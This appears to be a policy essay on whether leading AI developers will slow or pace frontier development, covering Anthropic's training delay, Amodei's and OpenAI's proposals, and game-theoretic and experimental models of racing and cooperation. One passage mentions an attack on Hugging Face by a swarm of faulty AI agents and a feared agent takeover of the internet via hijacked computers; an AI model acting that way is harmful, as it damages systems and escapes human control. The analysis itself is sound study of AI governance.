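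Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. Parekh says dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to safety and security work, and over 100 more are following, including several senior leads. The transfers could slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because a postponed training run can start in January, but a senior researcher who has moved to security will not be designing the run after it. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat any of them.

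### What did the pauses cost?

Neither company has published a figure for how much these limits have set it back. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and says in a later essay that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost." Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

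Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is roughly 1.6 points, twice the margin by which Fable 5 took the lead in June. A company that delayed a release by six weeks could therefore easily lose the lead, but most customers would still find its model about as good as the leader's. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is right, Anthropic could also lose six weeks and still advance much faster than it did in 2025.

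Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares, which were listed on November 19, had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before the announcement, so some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. One day's trading is weak evidence that shareholders like caution, and they might react differently if Anthropic lost customers to a better model.

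A company that is short of computing power may also give up less by slowing down than it seems to. In early September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had so little spare capacity at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage makes OpenAI's interest in a pause weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, though it doesn't mean Altman's concern is insincere.

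### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic once promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require this. The promise always had exceptions. The policy's first version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

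Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. In a statement quoted by Axios, Anthropic argued that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

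The original pledge depended mainly on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Under the new policy, a pause also depends on how far the company is ahead of its competitors, and it is seldom far enough ahead to meet that condition.

The other two leading developers have written similar escape clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its own safety protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

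These clauses reasonably protect each company from being the only one to wait, but they also make its promise depend on its confidence in the others. One careless competitor close to the lead could give all three a reason to loosen their rules. A developer that wants to know whether OpenAI will keep to its framework therefore also has to predict what xAI and Meta will do.

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that developers should build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In November it delayed its own model without waiting for such a mechanism, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. The company is evidently willing to accept some delay when it chooses to, but competitors can no longer count on it to do so, and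 an agreement would need that predictability.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he came to think investing in safety was no longer enough. He writes that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

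He thought proposals to slow down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from models too weak to plan or deceive. Current models give them plenty to study. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

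1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already done.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

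Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead, so a company can support it much more easily than a pause of its own.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" in Amodei's essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees. Staff support matters because a leading developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. In his second essay, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in those practices.

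### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His only specific promise concerned embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Neither man endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

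Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the least enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is at least consistent, since a company that can delay a model by itself may see no need for a common rule. But it doesn't address Amodei's worry about what happens when a company would lose its place by delaying. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers train on, disagreed with Amodei outright, according to Parekh.

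The plan most needs the cooperation of the United States and China, and both governments were hostile to it. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins," Alberto reports, while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

### What the second essay adds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 30, Amodei (2026) turned from what companies might agree on to five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. The table compares his proposals, as Parekh and Diario TI describe them, with what Anthropic already does.

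| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports and lets METR review parts of them |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release, training or internal use | Admits outside testers who cannot block anything |
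| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has admitted METR on roughly these terms since October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | An initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has delayed one model by at least six weeks and paused general releases |

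The fourth principle gives an unusually clear measure of how much competition matters. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right if it bound everyone, but Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, but it probably also reflects how long the company thinks it can wait while OpenAI and Google don't.

In the fifth principle, Amodei calls for a qualified agency to set the capability thresholds but offers no values for them, Diario TI notes. A company can support thresholds in general and still oppose any specific value that would block its next model.

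Critics said the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar said that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports much of the framework but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already has a safety framework written for California's SB 53, alongside the scaling policy it takes more seriously.

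Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. The objection is strong, because outsiders can't check a promise to stop that depends on the company's own belief. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove only the first of his three reasons, so his answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of competitors.

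### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

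They would measure the thresholds largely by perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better; models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before exceeding it.

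Perplexity has a serious weakness as a limit on pace because it measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously through later stages of training. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into units differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and it accepted some disadvantage by publishing the figures, since they gave competitors useful information.

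Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. They rely on an agreement among developers, which would leave the companies in control of the rule and presumably able to relax it together. Anthropic's Amodei wants a law, which would take that control away from the companies, though only if Congress acts.

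### Does any outsider have a veto?

No leading developer has yet given an outside body a veto over release. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay but did not ask for permission to end it. Neither the embedded evaluators nor the auditors required by the White House Accord can stop a launch. Amodei has gone furthest by asking for a law under which regulators could block Anthropic's own models. Anthropic could give an evaluator a similar power by contract without waiting for Congress.

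## When does a self-interested developer keep a shared rule?

Without an outside veto, a shared rule would depend on each company's own reasons for keeping it. Some executives surely care about safety, but their competitors can't verify that. Competitors will therefore want to know whether a company that cared only about its own results would keep the rule. Such a company would break it in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But the same few developers face each other again with every new generation of models, so a company that breaks a rule has to deal with the others later.

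### One gain against many losses

Suppose the leading developers agree on a release rule and then compete over a long series of rounds. In each round a company earns *R* if everyone keeps the rule, *P* if everyone breaks it, and *T* if it alone breaks it. *T* is the largest of these payoffs and *P* the smallest. The companies also understand that after any breach they will all drop the rule for good. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher for a more patient company. Whether a company keeps the rule then takes four steps to work out:

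1. Keeping the rule forever earns *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* / (1 − *d*).
2. Breaking it earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*).
3. The company keeps the rule if *R* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With invented payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold for *d* is 2/4, or 0.50. At that value, keeping the rule is worth 6 in total, the same as breaking it (5 + 1).

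Economists use the same calculation to explain price-fixing. *Triggering Inspections*, an article on cartels, gives the inequality in step 3 as the condition for firms to stay in a cartel. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, applies it to two firms that share a market at a high price. Either firm could undercut the other slightly and take the whole market for one round, but a price war would then eliminate both firms' profits. The threshold is again 0.50. It rises to 0.67 with three firms and, by the same formula, to 0.80 with five, because each firm gets a smaller share by cooperating and gains more by cheating. AI developers don't divide a fixed market so neatly, but an agreement among five of them would probably also be harder to sustain than one between two.

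Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation must hurt a firm that cheats enough to deter it, and that retaliating must be in the other firms' interest. Here, the threat to drop the rule is believable because no company wants to be the only one waiting. The escape clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks are a mild version of this threat.

With permanent retaliation, however, competitors who misread one test result could destroy the agreement over a breach that never happened. If they instead return to the rule after two rounds of punishment, the threshold in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Cheating becomes somewhat more tempting, but a patient company would still comply.

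### How long can a breach stay hidden?

All this assumes that the others discover a breach by the end of the round. If they need *L* rounds, a company that cheats collects *T* for *L* rounds before its payoff falls to *P*. The condition for keeping the rule is then that *d* to the power *L* is at least (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the longer detection takes, the more patient a company must be to keep the rule.

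The leader may also lose less from retaliation. With the best model and the most customers, it might do well even if everyone broke the rule. Suppose it earns *P* = 2.5 in that case, while *T* and *R* stay the same. Its threshold is then 2/2.5, or 0.80, even when the others discover a breach within one round.

| Rounds until discovery | Lowest *d* at which a typical developer complies (*P* = 1) | Lowest *d* at which the leader complies (*P* = 2.5) |
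|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The leader is also hard to deter with temporary punishment. Each round of retaliation lowers its payoff by only 0.5, and it gained 2 by cheating, so the others would have to retaliate for more than four rounds to leave even a very patient leader worse off for cheating.

Ordinary commercial discount rates easily meet every threshold in the table, so ordinary impatience for profit would not make a developer cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if a firm can borrow freely at an interest rate *r* per round, its discount factor is 1 / (1 + *r*). A threshold of 0.50 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per round. If a round lasts a quarter and a company discounts future profits at 10% a year, its *d* is about 0.98, which is high enough for it to keep the rule in every case shown.

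How quickly competitors notice a violation would vary a lot between rules. They would notice an early release the same day, but a secret training run could stay hidden for months, and so could heavy internal use of a model no outsider has seen. Developers could therefore enforce a release rule by retaliation more easily than a limit on the pace of development. Evaluators inside the companies would shorten the delay, provided they can tell competitors enough. Redactions as heavy as those in METR's October assessment of Anthropic would make it hard for a competitor to decide whether to retaliate.

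### When the race might end

Retaliation works only if the race continues long enough for it to happen. The race could end because one developer gains a lead that the others can never close, or because a company leaves the field. If the race has a probability *q* of ending after each round, a company receives next round's profit only with probability 1 − *q*, and its effective discount factor falls from *d* to *d* × (1 − *q*).

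In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) model a race that has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. They set the discount factor at 0.8 only to account for this chance. At 0.8, the typical developer in the example above keeps the rule if the others discover a breach within three rounds, but not if they need four. The leader is exactly at its threshold when discovery takes one round, so even slight impatience would lead it to cheat.

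The same formula shows how likely an early end to the race can be before breaking the rule becomes more profitable than keeping it. We again assume that a round lasts a quarter and that companies discount profits at 10% a year. If breaches are discovered within a quarter, the typical developer keeps the rule as long as the race has less than about a 49% chance of ending each quarter. If discovery takes a year, this limit falls to 14%. For the leader, the limits are 18% and 3%. The exact percentages depend on invented payoffs, but they show that when discovery is slow, a leader that can do without the rule may break it over a small chance that the race will soon end.

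A company's decision depends on what it believes, so a board that expects AI to start building its own successors very soon may cheat because it thinks competitors will never get the chance to retaliate, even if it is wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, similarly notes that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one.

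A known end date would be worse still, so some uncertainty about the end helps. If every company knew which round was the last, none would have a reason to keep the rule in that round. Because they would all expect the rule to be broken then anyway, the threat of retaliation would not deter anyone from breaking it in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start.

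Ivaldi and colleagues explain that firms also have less to lose from a price war if they expect new competitors to erode their profits anyway. Open-weight AI models are close behind closed ones, so companies that keep a shared rule may not benefit for long unless it also covers the developers of open-weight models.

### What institutions add

In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) asked when self-interested parties would cooperate without a central authority. He studied pairs of players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In tit for tat, the strategy most closely associated with his work, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

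Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied these ideas to governments. He considered how their interests conflict, how many of them there are and how much they care about future dealings with each other, which he called the shadow of the future. He also discussed whether governments can recognize a breach and respond to the one that committed it. AI developers would struggle to direct their response at the developer that broke a rule, even if they recognized the breach. If Google broke a release rule and everyone else dropped it in response, Meta would also suffer for Google's cheating.

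The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that a long future can also make parties hold out longer for better terms, according to *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, an anonymous set of reading notes on Wikisum. A developer that expects to live under a pacing rule for a decade has good reason to fight over every threshold in it. The calculations above leave out this bargaining because they start from a rule that everyone has already agreed on.

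Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the fullest account of how institutions help, distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each party's selfish policy already suits the others. Parties that cooperate change what they do in response to what others want, possibly without negotiating. Altman matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators within a day. That was cooperation if OpenAI changed its plans because of Anthropic. If OpenAI was about to make the same promise anyway, it was harmony, and we learn little from it about how the two companies would handle a conflict.

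Keohane uses the term "international regime" for the rules, procedures and shared expectations that governments build in a given area. Regimes can seldom force anyone to comply, but they provide information about who is complying, which shortens the detection lag. In the example, cutting the lag from four rounds to one lowers the threshold from 0.84 to 0.50 for a typical developer, and from 0.95 to 0.80 for the leader. Regimes also make bargaining easier. A standing body with settled procedures would spare developers from negotiating a new agreement for every new kind of model.

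Linking issues gives a developer more to lose by cheating. For example, developers might agree that any company breaking the release rule also loses access to shared warnings about security flaws. If losing the warnings lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5 per round, its payoff after a breach drops from 2.5 to 2, and its threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Reputation has a similar effect, because a company known for cheating will find it harder to get good terms in its next agreement. Axelrod and Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argue that whether reciprocity succeeds depends on both institutions and links between issues, and that perceptions are often decisive.

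Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the dominant power that set them up. Developers might likewise stay in an agreement under conditions in which they would not have created it. However, Keohane's main examples are economic institutions among governments that expected to deal with each other for decades, while an AI agreement would have to survive a change in the leading developer about once a quarter.

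Institutions can also attract the wrong members. According to Wikisum, Keohane recognizes that the states most eager to cooperate may have the least to give and the most to take. A developer that asks for a pause after falling behind fits this description well.

### How much trust does a developer need?

Askell and colleagues treat responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. In their model a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can still compete hard on everything else. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates, and let *S* be the payoff for cooperating alone. Cooperating is then rational if *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. The inequality yields five factors that favor cooperation:

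- High trust: each company is confident that the other will cooperate (a high *p*).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot when both cooperate (a high *R*).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates alone (*S* is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation (a low *T*).
- Shared downside: both do badly when neither cooperates (a low *P*).

The leader's problem in the earlier example is a weak shared downside.

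The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*. It becomes an assurance game if *R* is greater than *T*. Lawsuits, regulators or lost customers can cause this by reducing *T*, as can a shared risk of catastrophe. Askell and colleagues think legal, regulatory and market pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

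Repetition can have the same effect without any change in the payoffs of a single round. Suppose each company either keeps the rule until somebody breaks it, or breaks it from the start. With *d* = 0.9 and *S* = 0, the totals over all rounds are:

| Developer | Both keep it | Keeps it, rival breaks it | Breaks it, rival keeps it | Both break it | Confidence needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
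| Typical (*P* = 1) | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 6% |
| Leader (*P* = 2.5) | 30 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 50% |

Both developers now prefer to keep the rule if the other does, because 0.9 is above both thresholds. A developer below its threshold would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and would break the rule even if it trusted the other to keep it. Now each developer's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to comply, and the leader needs far more trust. A leader that wants both to comply will still break the rule if it is only 40% sure that the other will keep it.

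Askell and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model leaves out some complications. Real cooperation comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether an action breaks an agreement. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not true in every industry. Where latecomers do just as well, a developer loses little by waiting, and the problem is smaller.

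### Laboratory races

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a technology company, and chose in every round whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

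Unsafe choices also raised the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this setback, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

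In an unplanned analysis without interaction effects, players had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This effect narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safely, those who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

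The game also differs from the one behind the repeated-game condition because answering Unsafe with Unsafe did not punish the opponent in that round. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 units each, while two who both chose Safe earned only 1. Any loss from choosing Unsafe came at the end of the race. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even in the riskiest group, a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

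Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players chose it 56% of the time, and they differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

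These numbers are weak evidence of how careful the models are in general. Pham and colleagues checked whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers changed the prompt to describe a model's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer used such a simulation to predict a competitor's choices, the result would depend mostly on how the developer had worded the prompt.

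The human results don't transfer easily to a company's board either. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and they made quick decisions against a stranger they couldn't talk to. Directors have months to decide, lawyers to advise them and legal duties to meet, and they know who their competitors are. They also have billions at stake, which could make them more cautious or more ruthless. The game also left out the harm a serious AI accident could do to many other people, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

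Players also saw their opponent's last choice immediately and without error, which AI developers cannot do. They had no shared rule to keep or break. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and liability to future versions. An experiment would come much closer to the choice developers face if players signed a rule and an inspector reported breaches after one round in some races and after four in others.

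## Does being ahead make a developer more or less willing to hold back?

In a simple repeated game, the players start every round level, but in an AI race, progress accumulates. A developer that trains a model in secret for three months is still ahead when the others find out. Economists and political scientists have built models in which leads last, and they disagree about how a lead affects a company's behavior. The lead gives the company time to spare for safety work, but also a position to protect.

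### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known early model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster.

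Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by 0.3. If losing would be as bad for them as a disaster, the follower loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If losing to a safe AI is worth half as much as winning, the follower has less reason to drop its precautions, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In both cases, a bigger lead would make the race safer, and two equally capable teams would take no precautions.

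Anthropic's current scaling policy follows much the same logic, since it makes a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead. The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team can't slow down to see whether its rival will do the same.

### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's first essay on pacing. They ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow to a safe pace without government help. In their model, firms can adjust their choices over time.

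In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*.

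In the paper's pacing profile, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then holds back until the follower or the threshold catches up. When the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until the threshold reaches them, then advance with it at speed *g*. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever.

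Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own behavior alone. This depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of its own. A firm that slows alone loses (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk as an "effective hazard," the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. There are three cases:

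- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

One of the paper's examples sets *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. For each unit of the leader's current profit, racing immediately is worth 0.345 in total. Waiting is worth about 0.370 if the follower catches up and then paces too, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do, as in the assurance game.

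### How a large lead changes the choice

In the same example, if the follower will pace once it catches up, the leader does better to wait when its lead is less than about 0.29 and to keep racing when its lead is larger. Waiting is worth 1/3 + *e*^(−6*G*)/15, where *G* is the size of the lead. This falls from 0.370 at a lead of 0.1 to 0.337 at a lead of 0.5, while racing is worth 0.345 at any lead.

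A larger lead makes the leader less willing to hold back, which is the opposite of what happens in *Racing to the Precipice*. The follower takes longer to close a larger gap, and the leader's advantage shrinks throughout that time. The safe period in which both firms pace also starts later, so it is worth less to the leader today. A leader at the threshold will eventually hold back regardless of the size of its lead only if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff.

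A leader far above the safety threshold races forever, because waiting would mean giving up a lot of growth while its existing models remained dangerous. A company that would have paced a year ago may therefore prefer to race now, even if its lead hasn't changed. Faster progress in safety, a higher risk of disaster and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

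Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that is supposed to pace can then race unnoticed. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has built a lead equal to the lag times (1 − *g*). The rival can race in response but can't catch up, because both firms have the same top speed.

A long lag therefore does more damage here than in a repeated game, where a cheat's extra profit stops soon after discovery. Pacing fails at a low effective hazard however short the lag is, and survives at a high one however long it is. At hazards in between, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, the lag can be at most about 0.6 units of the model's time, which is long enough for a cheat to build a hidden lead of 0.3.

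Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing a firm's internal progress before deployment. The firm could even gain by committing to this openness, because its rival would then have less reason to race as a precaution. Heavy redactions would weaken this effect.

The model leaves out some important features of the real race. It has only two firms, and the follower can catch up but can never overtake a leader that keeps racing. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas Anthropic and METR couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. Anthropic also moved staff from capability work to safety partly in the hope of speeding safety up, but the model can't show the benefit of that because its safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, *g*, whatever the firms do.

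### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan (2026) asks how much faster developers race than they would under a common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower developer is better prepared at each stage, but it is also exposed to the danger for more months.

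The developers go faster than they would if they set their pace jointly, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chances of winning it. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are level. But if all three arrive a month earlier, nobody's chances change. Second, each developer puts its competitors at risk. A catastrophe at one company would destroy the value of all three, but each company considers only its own loss, a third of the total.

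Gan calculates a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. For each of *N* racing developers, it is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *κ* measures how strongly a head start affects the contest and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of the period. With *N* = 3, *κ* = 7.5% a month and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

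| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One developer follows the common rule alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 69 months for that one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
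| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a ban on capability research, and no leading company has proposed anything like it. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most a year, it achieves about 40% of the reduction in risk.

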